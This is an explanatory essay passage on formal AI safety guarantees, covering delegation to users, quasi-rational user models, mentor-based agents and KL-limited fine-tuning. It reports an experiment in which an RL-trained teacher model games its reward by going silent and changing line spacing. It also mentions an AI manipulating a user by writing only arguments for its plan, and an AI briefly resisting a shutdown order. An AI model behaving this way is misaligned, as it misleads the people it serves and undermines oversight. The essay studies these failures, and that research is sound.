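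An exhaustive search can prove a strategy best only under the rules it assumes. The AI could try every possible order in a simulation of the shop and prove that the weather-based one comes out best, but the proof would not show that the simulation matches the town, and under the bad hypotheses it doesn't. Petrik and colleagues point out more generally that a policy optimized for an inaccurate model is not guaranteed to do as well as the baseline. Superior information should therefore lower the price of safety most in chess, mathematics and other work with fixed and known rules, and much less in shops and hospitals.

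The AI might also share its information with the user. In an earlier discussion, Kosoy imagined a user who keeps a diary and acts on complicated plans only after writing down her reasoning. To follow a plan of its own, the AI would first have to write an explanation that the user could have written and would find convincing. The shopkeeper may never order stock based on a weather model, but she might well do so after reading a page in her own style about last summer's unsold umbrellas. The explanation changes what she would plausibly do next, so the plan could enter the support without any change in the rule. Kosoy admitted that this is not enough to prevent manipulation, because the AI could write down every argument for the plan that the user might think of and omit every argument against it.

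### If the prior is wrong

Kosoy's inequality limits the damage in the true universe. Every term in its average is zero or positive, so if the true universe has a prior probability of w, the AI's shortfall there is at most ε/w. With ε at 0.01 and w at 0.5, the AI can fall short of the user by at most 0.02. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 universes, the limit rises to 10, which has no effect when values run from 0 to 1. The designers could restore a limit of 0.02 by cutting ε to 0.00002, but then the AI could take a strange action only if hardly any of its hypotheses implied that the action would do worse than the user.

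If the true universe isn't among the hypotheses, there is no limit of this kind. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes points out that the hypotheses can't include a complete description of the real world, because the world contains the computer that runs the AI. Kosoy's response, infra-Bayesianism, replaces each single probability distribution with a set of distributions, so a hypothesis can be true without being complete. For example, a hypothesis can require every odd-numbered digit in a sequence to be zero and leave the even-numbered ones open.

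Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised the same worry about Kosoy's 2019 method. He thought the main difficulty was having the right hypotheses to begin with. Kosoy replied that any generally intelligent system needs a prior that covers a rich range of hypotheses and favours simple ones, and that safety doesn't require a substantially different prior. Shah wasn't convinced. He expected far more hypotheses to produce capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe, and he doubted that anyone would build an AI with an explicit prior. Kosoy thought the second point didn't matter, because by "prior" she meant roughly whatever probabilities give the best performance guarantee for the algorithm, even if nobody wrote them down.

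That may be enough for a theorem about overall performance, but not for deciding whether the AI may place the weather-based order. That decision depends on whether the bad hypotheses have a probability of 1% or 5%, so someone, or some part of the system, has to be able to estimate that probability roughly correctly. Byrnes thinks that building a very good prior, with concepts that no human has yet thought of, is almost as hard as the whole problem of making advanced AI safe.

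A prior may also contain a hypothesis that works like a hostile agent, predicting correctly for years until one false prediction would do irreparable harm. Kosoy argues that delegation protects against this. When the hostile hypothesis disagrees with the others about a critical choice, the AI delegates, sees what the user does and drops the hypothesis. This works only if the AI still gives the other hypotheses enough weight to notice the disagreement. It also depends on delegating to the user, so it doesn't protect an AI that is confident enough to act without her.

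### A criterion for users too complex to model

Before she proposed the Hippocratic principle, Kosoy had worried about an AI that is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but can't model the user's beliefs well enough to know that it shouldn't. A guarantee that assumes an accurate model promises nothing in that case. Her criterion of dangerousness is meant to cover it. Choose any event S that the AI can observe, such as the shop closing on Friday. Then compare two histories:

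$$\text{dangerousness}_S=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{baseline until }S]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{AI until }S]$$

The baseline is some fairly safe policy, such as leaving things to the user. After S, the best policy by the user's own beliefs takes over in both histories. If the AI has merely had a poor week running a shop, that policy can make up most of the difference over the following years, so the dangerousness is small. If the AI has signed away the shop's lease, even the best policy can't make up the difference, so the dangerousness is large. Kosoy also applied the criterion to an AI that receives an order to shut down. An AI with low dangerousness might resist briefly if that did no lasting damage, but it wouldn't do anything irreversible to the user to stop her from trying to shut it down.

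Kosoy wanted dangerousness to be low in every reality that meets a few basic assumptions, for example that the baseline is fairly safe and that the user's beliefs don't change too fast. This is much stricter than requiring a low average over the prior. If the weather-based order would ruin the shop for good in one such reality, it would fail the criterion even if the prior gave that reality a probability of 1%, or one in a million. The criterion protects the user from a mistaken prior by ruling out strategies that a confident prior would have allowed, which raises the price of safety again.

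To act at all, the AI needs evidence that doesn't depend on its prior. Kosoy suggested testing its predictions of the user's answers to questions drawn at random from a fixed pool. If its true error rate were 1% or more, it would predict 300 answers in a row correctly at most 5% of the time, regardless of its prior. The AI could then restrict itself to actions that such evidence shows to be safe, and follow the baseline if it can't find a model that predicts well.

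An error rate below 1% describes a typical question from the pool, but an AI that searches for the plan with the best predicted answer may land on one of the rare questions it gets wrong. Kosoy also noted that a user might approve of a plan and then change her mind on hearing a good objection, and no amount of testing can make the AI certain that no such objection exists. Kosoy thought it may be impossible to keep dangerousness low if safety requires the AI to consider every possible rebuttal.

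Even where the criterion is achievable, an AI can meet it without being useful, because an AI that always follows the baseline has a dangerousness of zero. Kosoy relied on a second guarantee for usefulness, that the AI's performance, judged by the user's beliefs, comes close to the best. This guarantee does require a prior under which the AI can model those beliefs accurately.

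## What can be gained by assuming a quasi-rational user, and what happens if the assumption is false

Kosoy wrote that an AI might "exploit" an assumption that the user is quasi-rational, meaning that the AI would use the assumption in its planning. Her comment doesn't define "quasi-rational", but her other work contains several precise assumptions that would fit the term, and she has ranked three of them by how much they demand of the user. Delegative inverse reinforcement learning demands the most, because the user must be more likely to take the best action than any other. In delegative reinforcement learning, the user must sometimes take the best action and must never enter a trap. Timeline-driven learning, which relies on the user's running forecasts, demands the least.

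A stronger assumption about the user lets the AI infer more from the same behaviour, so it can lower the price of safety further. But a stronger assumption is also more likely to be false, and an AI that relies on a false assumption can do worse than the user would have done alone.

### What the delegative theorems promise

In delegative inverse reinforcement learning, only the user can see the reward, so the AI has to work out what she wants from what she does. Kosoy limits how often the user may take a bad action compared with her favourite one:

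$$\pi^u(a\mid h)\le e^{-\beta\,\ell(h,a)}\,\max_{a'}\pi^u(a'\mid h)$$

Here the loss ℓ is the share of all future value that disappears if the user takes action a in situation h, even if she chooses perfectly afterwards. β measures her rationality. The higher β is, the faster an action's probability must fall as its loss grows.

Kosoy's illustration has three actions, which might be buttons. One gives a point at every press, another gives nothing, and the last ends all scoring forever. Suppose the AI plans over roughly 1,000 rounds and β is also 1,000. Pressing the idle button once loses a thousandth of the total value, so the user must press the scoring button at least e (about 2.7) times as often as the idle one. Pressing the fatal button loses everything, so the probability that she presses it can be at most about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. She might still waste 27% of her presses,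 so she is sure of only 73% of the points. The AI delegates to her for a while, notices which button she presses most, and then presses it every time, collecting nearly all the points.

The difficulty is that the user has to be more rational the longer the AI's horizon t. The AI loses a little value when it acts on an imperfect guess and a little when it delegates to an imperfect user, so delegating more readily means fewer bad guesses but more of her mistakes. At the best balance, the average loss from both sources is around t^(2/3)/β, which vanishes as t grows only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). A fixed level of care is therefore not enough over long periods. Somebody with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip at each decision will very probably survive a thousand decisions, but almost certainly not ten million.

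*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) weakens the assumption. The user only has to be "sane", meaning that she avoids traps and, in every situation, has more than some fixed probability, such as 5%, of taking a nearly optimal action. But the AI must be able to observe the reward directly, so it needs her behaviour only to learn what is safe.

The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper uses this assumption directly. The AI has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and how the user behaves in it. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the user might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because a sane user never enters a trap. If even one hypothesis implies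 that she would never take it, the AI lets her act instead, and what she does is evidence about which hypotheses are right. The AI drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff.

Kosoy proves that as the horizon t grows, the average loss per round shrinks like t^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows like t^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long therefore takes about ten times as many delegations and cuts the upper bound on the average loss to a tenth.

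This loss is regret against the best policy for the true environment. The AI's performance approaches the best possible, so in the long run the price of safety falls to zero. A quantilizer can't come close to this because it will never follow a long plan that the user would almost never complete, whereas a delegative AI can learn to follow such a plan every time. This relies on the assumption that, in every situation, the user sometimes takes the best action. The best policy then consists entirely of actions she sometimes takes, so the AI loses nothing by ignoring all others.

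The theorem guarantees much less over realistic periods of time. With ten hypotheses, five actions and a user who is right at least 5% of the time, the bound on regret exceeds the worst possible regret until the horizon passes about 58 million rounds, even if we take the theorem's unspecified constant to be 1. With 1,000 hypotheses, the horizon must pass more than 10²⁰ rounds. The algorithm may learn much faster than the bound implies, but the proof doesn't show that it will. Oddly, lowering the user's minimum from 5% to 0.5% raises the bound on regret by only about 70%, though it allows about five times as many delegations.

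Michael Cohen, who worked with Hutter on the pessimistic agent, doubted whether the 2017 result covers traps. In a comment on the essay, he pointed to a step in a proof that discards every state the agent can't reach from its starting point. He wrote that this could leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, in which an agent can always get back to any state. Nobody answered him, but the doubt looks mistaken. A trap is a state that an agent can reach but can't leave, so discarding unreachable states doesn't discard the traps. The 2019 paper also states its bound for environments with traps.

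The theorem's main limit is that the user has to avoid every trap. Kosoy extends the 2017 result to corruption by also assuming that an uncorrupted user never takes an action that could lead to corruption. The shopkeeper, whose mistyped orders produce false records, wouldn't qualify. Kosoy called the requirement unrealistic for humans. She also said it makes the theory unsuitable for her main interest, using AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes the user can already avoid them all.

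### What the assumption adds in the shop

A version of the same assumption can improve on quantilization in the shopkeeper's case. Her probabilities for the five orders are 60% for A, 30% for B, 9% for C (based on past sales), 1% for D (the wrong field) and zero for E (based on a weather model). Suppose the AI assumes that the best action has a probability of at least 5% under her policy, and that no action is better than it looks. The best action must be A, B or C, and none of these looks better than 0.80, so the software's figure of 0.95 for D must be false. The AI chooses C every week and gets 0.80, which reduces the price of safety from 0.27, the quantilizer's best result, to 0.19.

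By the same reasoning, the AI concludes that E's figure of 0.99 is false, but that figure is correct. The shopkeeper takes the best action in the shop with probability zero, so she doesn't meet the assumption. The AI still benefits from making the assumption, because C is the best of the actions she takes. A more careful assumption would be that the best of the actions she ever takes has a probability of at least 5%. That is true, and it rules out D without implying anything about E. The AI has no reason to choose E under either assumption, so the remaining 0.19 stays.

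The result also depends heavily on the cutoff.

| What the AI assumes about the user | Action it takes | True value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (quantilizer with φ at 0.1) | C 90%, D 10% | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Best action has at least 1% | D | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action has at least 5% | C | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Best action has at least 10% | B | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Best action is her likeliest | A | 0.50 | 0.49 |

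Any cutoff above 1% and up to 9% gives the right answer, but the designers would have to know this range in advance. With a cutoff of 1%, D remains a candidate and the AI chooses it every week. A cutoff of 10% excludes C, and the AI does worse than a quantilizer that doesn't assume the user is quasi-rational. Under the strongest assumption, that her most likely action is the best, the AI repeats last week's order forever. That assumption is false here, and the repeated order is worth 0.50, less than the 0.552 she averages without the AI.

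The Hippocratic principle limits this damage if the AI treats the assumption as uncertain. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to the 1% cutoff being right and D being best, and 10% to D being worthless. Each time it places order D instead of leaving the choice to the shopkeeper, it loses 0.552 if D is worthless. With an allowance of 0.01, it may choose D at most 18% of the time. If it were 99% sure of the assumption, it could choose D every week. Designers who build quasi-rationality into the prior as a certainty therefore lose the principle's protection if the assumption is false.

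### From her choices to actions she has never taken

To choose E with good reason, the AI has to learn what the user values and work out how well an untried action would serve it. The standard tool is the Boltzmann model, which treats a person as a noisy optimizer. She may take any action, but she takes better ones more often:

$$\pi^u(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(a)-Q(b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi^u(a)}{\pi^u(b)}$$

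Q(a) is the value of action a to her, and β again measures her rationality. When β is zero, she picks at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best action. An observer can use the second equation to calculate how much better she considers one action than another from how often she takes each.

Applying this directly to the shopkeeper's orders gives poor results. She places order A most often, so A comes out best, and E, with a probability of zero, comes out infinitely bad. The model is more useful when the AI applies it to the results she chooses between. Suppose she sometimes has to choose between turning customers away and being left with unsold crates, and knows which choice will lead to which. She accepts an unsold crate 80% of the time to avoid turning away three customers. When only one customer is at stake, she turns the customer away 65% of the time. If c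 is the cost to her of a lost customer and w the cost of a wasted crate, then with β set to 1,

$$3c-w=\ln\frac{80}{20}\approx1.39,\qquad w-c=\ln\frac{65}{35}\approx0.62$$

Solving gives a cost of about 1.0 for each customer turned away and 1.6 for each crate wasted. Suppose that C usually results in three customers turned away and two crates wasted, a total cost of 6.2, and that the AI predicts one of each for E, a cost of 2.6. The AI can then rank E above C, although she has never placed an order like E. Its remaining uncertainty is mostly about the weather model and much less about her wishes.

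Her inconsistency helps the AI. If she always chose the crate in the first case and always lost the customer in the second, the AI would learn only that a crate matters more to her than one customer and less than three. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes the same point about a cook choosing between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. Error-free choices reveal the order of the cook's preferences but not their strength, however many choices the AI sees.

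The method values an untried action by features that the user has already weighed in other choices. If the weather service also required her customers' home addresses, the AI couldn't infer from her decisions about crates how much she minds. An AI that left this feature out of its model would rank E just as highly as before.

### When she avoids an action

The theft in the invoice example and the shopkeeper's weather-based order both have a probability of zero. But the first user has considered the theft, or at least could have, while the shopkeeper may never have heard of weather models. An AI that assumes users dislike every action they avoid will miss E, while one that assumes they avoid actions out of ignorance may empty the account.

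The ignorant user is often the one who most needs the AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a user who consults an AI assistant because she expects it to recommend improvements she can't find herself. To tell whether a user avoids an option because she doesn't know about it or because she dislikes it, the AI needs evidence beyond her habits. It could tell the shopkeeper about weather models and see what she does next, or look at how she responded to other new methods after hearing of them.

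Habits cause the opposite error, because the AI mistakes a common action for a valued one. Suppose it compares two hypotheses under the Boltzmann model. Under the first, A is best for the shopkeeper and C is poor, and the predicted probabilities match her real behaviour. The second swaps the probabilities of A and C. In a typical week, her orders multiply the odds in favour of A by about 2.6. After ten weeks the odds are around 16,000 to 1, although C is the better order. Because the model doesn't account for habits, more observation makes the AI surer of the wrong answer.

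The same behaviour can support the opposite conclusion if the AI knows more about her situation. Suppose that in only one week in ten she has a free hour to go through past sales, and that she places order C in nine out of ten of those weeks. She still places order C in 9% of all weeks, but this is good evidence that she prefers C whenever she has the time.

People can also choose inconsistently without making an error. Benavoli and colleagues consider people who have several utility functions in mind and can't rank some options against each other. The shopkeeper might be unable to compare a more profitable order with one that keeps an old friend's bakery in business, and choose each half the time. The Boltzmann model implies that the two are equally good to her and that a slightly higher profit should make her prefer the more profitable order, but it may not.

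These errors also affect whether the AI asks her. Suppose it has a plan that will gain one point if good and lose one if bad. It can act, or ask her to approve or reject the plan. If the plan is good with probability p and she judges wrongly with probability q, acting is worth 2p − 1 on average and asking is worth p − q. Asking is better only if q is less than 1 − p, that is, if she is less likely to be wrong than the AI is. If p is 0.7, the AI should ask only if she errs less than 30% of the time. If p is 0.95, it should ask only if she errs less than 5% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues confirm the general result with models that learn from preferences: an AI has less reason to defer if it is sure what a person wants and considers that person irrational. After misreading the shopkeeper's habits for ten weeks, the AI would be sure what she wants and would consider her irrational.

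### Behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone cannot solve this problem. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including all her biases. They show that for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner turns those values into that behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the values are.

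All four of these accounts predict the shopkeeper's orders equally well:

| What she wants | How she plans | What an AI serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| A thriving shop | Sensibly, with habits and slips | Place order E |
| Nothing | By fixed routine | Anything |
| To place exactly the orders she places | Perfectly | Copy her |
| A ruined shop | As badly for that goal as she plans well for a thriving one | Ruin the shop |

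Watching the user in more situations doesn't help, because the different accounts of her behavior can predict the same actions there too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that without assumptions about the planner, whatever policy the AI follows, some set of values fits everything it has seen and gives that policy at least half the maximum regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't eliminate the silly accounts. The second and third accounts are hardly more complicated than a bare description of her behaviour. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the sign of the values and of the planner. But the sensible account needs a great deal of information to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

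One critic replied that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it works well. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and a similar trick gives silly explanations, such as an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that will ever happen. The critic also pointed out that the sensible account of a person can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate her behaviour, which the paper doesn't rule out. Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, and that we can also predict a person's behaviour without separating her values from her errors. Separating them is a further step that requires deciding, for example, that anchoring on an irrelevant number is a bias but paying more for better chocolate isn't. Armstrong doubted that any simple calculation could extract this distinction from behaviour.

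The critic has a fair point about simplicity, where the paper's argument is only semi-formal, but the objection doesn't affect the basic theorem, which concerns behaviour and assumes nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" that it can't derive from observation, and quasi-rationality is one of these. If the user sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap, the fourth account is impossible, because someone who wanted a ruined shop would sometimes ruin it. So the theorem doesn't refute Kosoy's approach, but it implies that people have to supply the assumption and that the AI can't confirm it just by watching the user.

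*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that knowing a person's behaviour and irrationalities would be enough to deduce her preferences. For the shopkeeper, that knowledge would include how rarely she has a free hour.

### How much a wrong model of the user matters

Theory suggests that small errors in the model of the user can matter a lot. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the usual models of how people's behaviour depends on their values. If the AI assumes that the user acts optimally, any error in that assumption can make its conclusions wrong. The Boltzmann model tolerates several kinds of error, and it leaves little ambiguity about her values as long as the AI uses them in the environment where it learned them. To try E, the AI has to leave that environment at least partly, so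 its conclusions about her values are least assured in the case where it could gain the most.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) compared eight models of the human player in a building game, where an assistant helps a person complete a structure without being told what it is. It trained assistants with each model and then paired each assistant with every model. Assistants trained with models that combined planning with imitation of people did best, with the pair completing more of the structure and the simulated human doing less of the work. Assistants trained with models of a rational or Boltzmann-rational player did worst. Because the partners were simulated, the comparison measures how well each assistant copes with other models of people, not with people themselves. It still suggests that assuming near-rationality for convenience can reduce performance, even in a game with no traps.

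Some researchers keep the Boltzmann model but let β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns from people's choices between a language model's answers. Earlier methods set β for a whole type of feedback or for each person. This one adjusts it to the particular answers, because some are more likely than others to trigger a bias. Suppose an answer is either one unit better than its rival or one unit worse. A single vote for it multiplies the odds that it is better by e^β, which is 7.4 when β is 2 but only 1.6 when β is 0.5. Lowering β therefore reduces the weight of votes that are likely to be biased, but somebody still has to identify those votes.

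Other work replaces the noise with a specific cause. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational choices as sensible choices by someone with an imperfect memory, and gives a method for inferring what that person currently believes. For example, a shopkeeper who orders too many umbrellas may have forgotten what happened last summer rather than come to like umbrellas more. The method assumes that both the user and the observer know how the world works, so it doesn't cover a shopkeeper who doesn't understand weather models. The researchers also expect their model of memory to be too simple for real people.

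Behaviour can still be a useful guide. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an online experiment, with real incentives, in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through past choices than through written instructions, largely because they had trouble putting their preferences into words. The benefit seemed greatest for those whose choices departed furthest from the standard economic model of rationality. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since an AI needs to identify a person's mistakes only when it tries to improve on their choices, and can learn to choose as they would without doing so.

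### Promising to match a mentor

Designers can also accept a weaker guarantee that doesn't assume the user ever takes the best action. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, which hands control to a trusted mentor when it detects a risk of a huge loss, is guaranteed in the long run to do at least nearly as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will come close to the best possible policy.

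Ebtekar and Cohen promise less because, in a completely general environment, an agent can be sure of eventually finding the best policy only if it tries every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Kosoy's delegative AI avoids this because a sane user sometimes takes the best action, so the AI can find it without doing anything she wouldn't plausibly do. A Golden Handcuffs agent's mentors may never take the best action, in which case the agent may never find it.

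The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times to learn what its mentors can do. The chance that one of these takeovers starts at step t is t^(−1/3), and they slowly get longer. If the agent discounts each future step by a further 10%, then around the millionth step the chance is 1% and a takeover lasts about 23 steps, so mentors are in control nearly a fifth of the time. Around the billionth step, their share is about 3%. Takeovers prompted by the risk of a loss add only a limited number of steps in total, however long the agent runs.

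If the shopkeeper is its only mentor, the agent is guaranteed her own average, 0.552. It may do better by repeating her good orders more often, but the theorem doesn't quantify the improvement. The agent can't try E until a mentor has, because "an order based on a weather model" is probably a short enough description for the safety guarantee to apply. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also misses harmless new actions and any result that requires superhuman ability.

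One demonstration by a mentor may not be enough to change this. For the agent's own optimizing to cause an event for the nth time, the proof requires

$$n\log_2^2(n+1)>L\cdot2^{-K-C}$$

where L is the size of the feared loss, K is the length of the event's description and C is a constant. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the event must already have happened 36 times. A larger L gives more protection against new disasters, but mentors then have to demonstrate a good new method more often before the agent adopts it.

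Adding mentors could raise the guarantee. A colleague who always works from past sales would raise it to 0.80, and one who is skilled with weather models would raise it to 0.99, provided the agent gives each a reasonable chance of taking over. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest more capable or adventurous mentors for this reason, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. But a mentor may have to take over in a situation she would never have got into herself. For example, a careful shopkeeper might handle her own stockroom perfectly but make a serious mistake with one that a more adventurous colleague had filled.

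## When the AI has only a learned model of the user

The guarantees for quantilizers and KL limits assume that the AI has the user's true policy. A real AI would have only a record of her past actions and a predictor trained on it. It would have to apply its cap or limit to the predictor's probabilities. In the invoice example, the user never logs in to a customer's bank account. A few thousand of her invoices aren't enough to establish that, so a predictor trained on them might give the theft a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with φ at 0.001 could then commit the theft one time in ten. The harm bound still holds, but the bound is now a multiple of the predictor's average harm, which includes thefts that the user would never commit.

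*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, which Cohen and colleagues published at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, is about this problem in reinforcement learning under a KL limit. This is a common way to fine-tune language models, and the base distribution is a model trained to predict human text. Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem hardly fades as predictors improve, and that even an ideally careful predictor has it.

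### Close to the predictor, far from the user

KL divergence depends on which policy comes first. Training rewards a predictor for giving high probability to what the user did, which keeps the divergence of the user from the predictor small. Giving some probability to things she never does increases this divergence very little. Safety depends on the divergence of the AI from the user, which training does not limit.

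Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose the user always lays the coin tails up, the predictor (written ξ) gives heads a probability of 1%, and the AI copies the predictor exactly. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^u\|\xi)=\ln\frac{1}{0.99}\approx0.01,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^a\|\xi)=0,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^a\|\pi^u)=\infty$$

The last figure is infinite because the AI sometimes lays the coin heads up but the user never does. By their Proposition 1, this can happen no matter how small the first two figures are required to be, since a better predictor may make heads rarer without ruling it out.

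An AI that only copies the predictor shows heads once in a hundred tries, which may do no harm. An optimizer is more dangerous because it searches all the options the predictor has not ruled out and makes the highest-scoring one more likely.

### What a careful predictor can't rule out

A user's honest invoices are evidence that she doesn't steal from customers, but if no customer has ever gone bankrupt, they are not evidence against the hypothesis that she will start stealing after the first bankruptcy. A careful predictor has to give such hypotheses some probability. If it also gives more probability to simple hypotheses, as good predictors do, simple behaviour will get a larger share than complicated behaviour. Maximizing a score by any available means is simple, because a short program can state the score and search for actions that raise it. After the first bankruptcy, ruthless maximization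 may therefore be fairly close to the predicted behaviour, even though the user would never do it.

To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long has a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. K(x) stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the score that the AI maximizes, E an event that has just happened for the first time, and h the history so far. Theorem 1 is that for any target v below the best achievable expected score, some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

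$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\big[K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\big]\ln 2$$

The third term is the length of a program for a number that the proof needs, the target multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the history. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. (The printed theorem has a slightly looser limit than this one, which comes from the proof.)

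The proof adds an instruction to each hypothesis about the user: behave as before until E happens, then follow π. If the sum in the brackets is n, the instruction adds at most n bits, so the altered hypothesis starts with at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability of the original. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so evidence before then doesn't change their relative odds. When E happens, the altered hypotheses together still have at least 2⁻ⁿ of the predictor's total probability, and all of them predict π. The predictor therefore gives any course of action after E at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that π gives it, which limits the divergence to n bits.

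With n at 30, the divergence is at most about 21 however long π runs, because only the switch adds to it.

As with the 20-step plan, a ratio cap gives more protection here than a KL limit. But a quantilizer with a φ small enough to find very unlikely solutions could also find the ruthless plan.

The theorem shows that more training data barely improves a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that any particular budget is too large. A budget of 20 is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. A program that searches for high-scoring policies would probably be much longer, so this budget might well exclude every policy that the proof constructs.

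The amount of data affects the formula only through K(E). In a long record, the simplest events have usually happened already, so the AI has to wait for one that is harder to describe. Proposition 2 is that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function of time that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof uses the event that the clock reaches step T. Most large numbers take many digits to describe, but some have short descriptions ("a trillion" is barely longer than "a million"), and there is always another such number ahead. The AI can imitate the predictor until the clock reaches one, which uses none of its KL budget.

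Cohen and colleagues see a parallel in self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If the problem occurs even with Solomonoff induction, we shouldn't expect to remove it by making a predictor reason more like that. A predictor that gave much less weight to sudden changes of behaviour might avoid the problem, but it would also be slower to notice when a user really did change.

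### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, which also played the student. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive it was from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. A conversation ended after 256 tokens.

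They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on KL divergence at each token. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to restrain it kept it from learning at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised that budget during training to either 10 or 20.

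With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to give empty replies, and the student then tended to do the same. The rating model scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few replies. After several blank turns, Mixtral itself is likely to produce more of them, so continued silence adds hardly any divergence. With a budget of 10, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of its budget to move towards both and partly succeeded.

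GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each one, with margins of error of two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 20 against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| Budget of 10 against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| Budget of 20 against budget of 10 | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

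More optimization therefore made the teaching worse and simpler. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the conversation's length but kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. The teacher with a budget of 10 was silent about as often as before, and the one with a budget of 20 was silent more often.

With a budget of 10, the teacher can always do something that the base model would do in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the trained teacher differs more from the real source of the data than from the base model, as their theory predicts. They are guessing about the data, however, and web text contains blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so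 a silent teacher may be less rare there than in a classroom.

They note that the experiment doesn't test the argument's claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing the reward. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian predictor, and they consider both it and the training too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The sample was small, with three teachers at a budget of 20 and four at a budget of 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The experiment does show an optimizer shifting a predictor towards simple behaviour with a modest KL divergence, and most of the theorem depends on that step.

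In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the result to adversarial images, in which a small change chosen to maximize some output fools an image classifier. The reader suggested checking that a conversation looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. That might catch the silent teacher, since one more blank line after several others looks normal but a summary of the lesson would be very odd. The reader noted that someone would need to test whether odd summaries really get low probabilities.

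### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of predictor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had presented it as an imitator in its own right. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages its hypotheses about the user. The pessimistic imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability under any hypothesis still worth taking seriously. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the AI asks the user to act.

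Suppose a customer has just gone bankrupt for the first time, and two hypotheses about the user remain.

| | Reminder | Phone call | Theft | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 (90% likely) | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 2 (10% likely) | 50% | 45% | 5% | |
| Ordinary average | 59% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |

The ordinary average assigns the theft a probability of 0.5%, which an optimizer can increase. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability, so any policy that sometimes steals has infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

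In general, let M(h) be the list of serious hypotheses after history h. The pessimistic imitator's probability for an action a is

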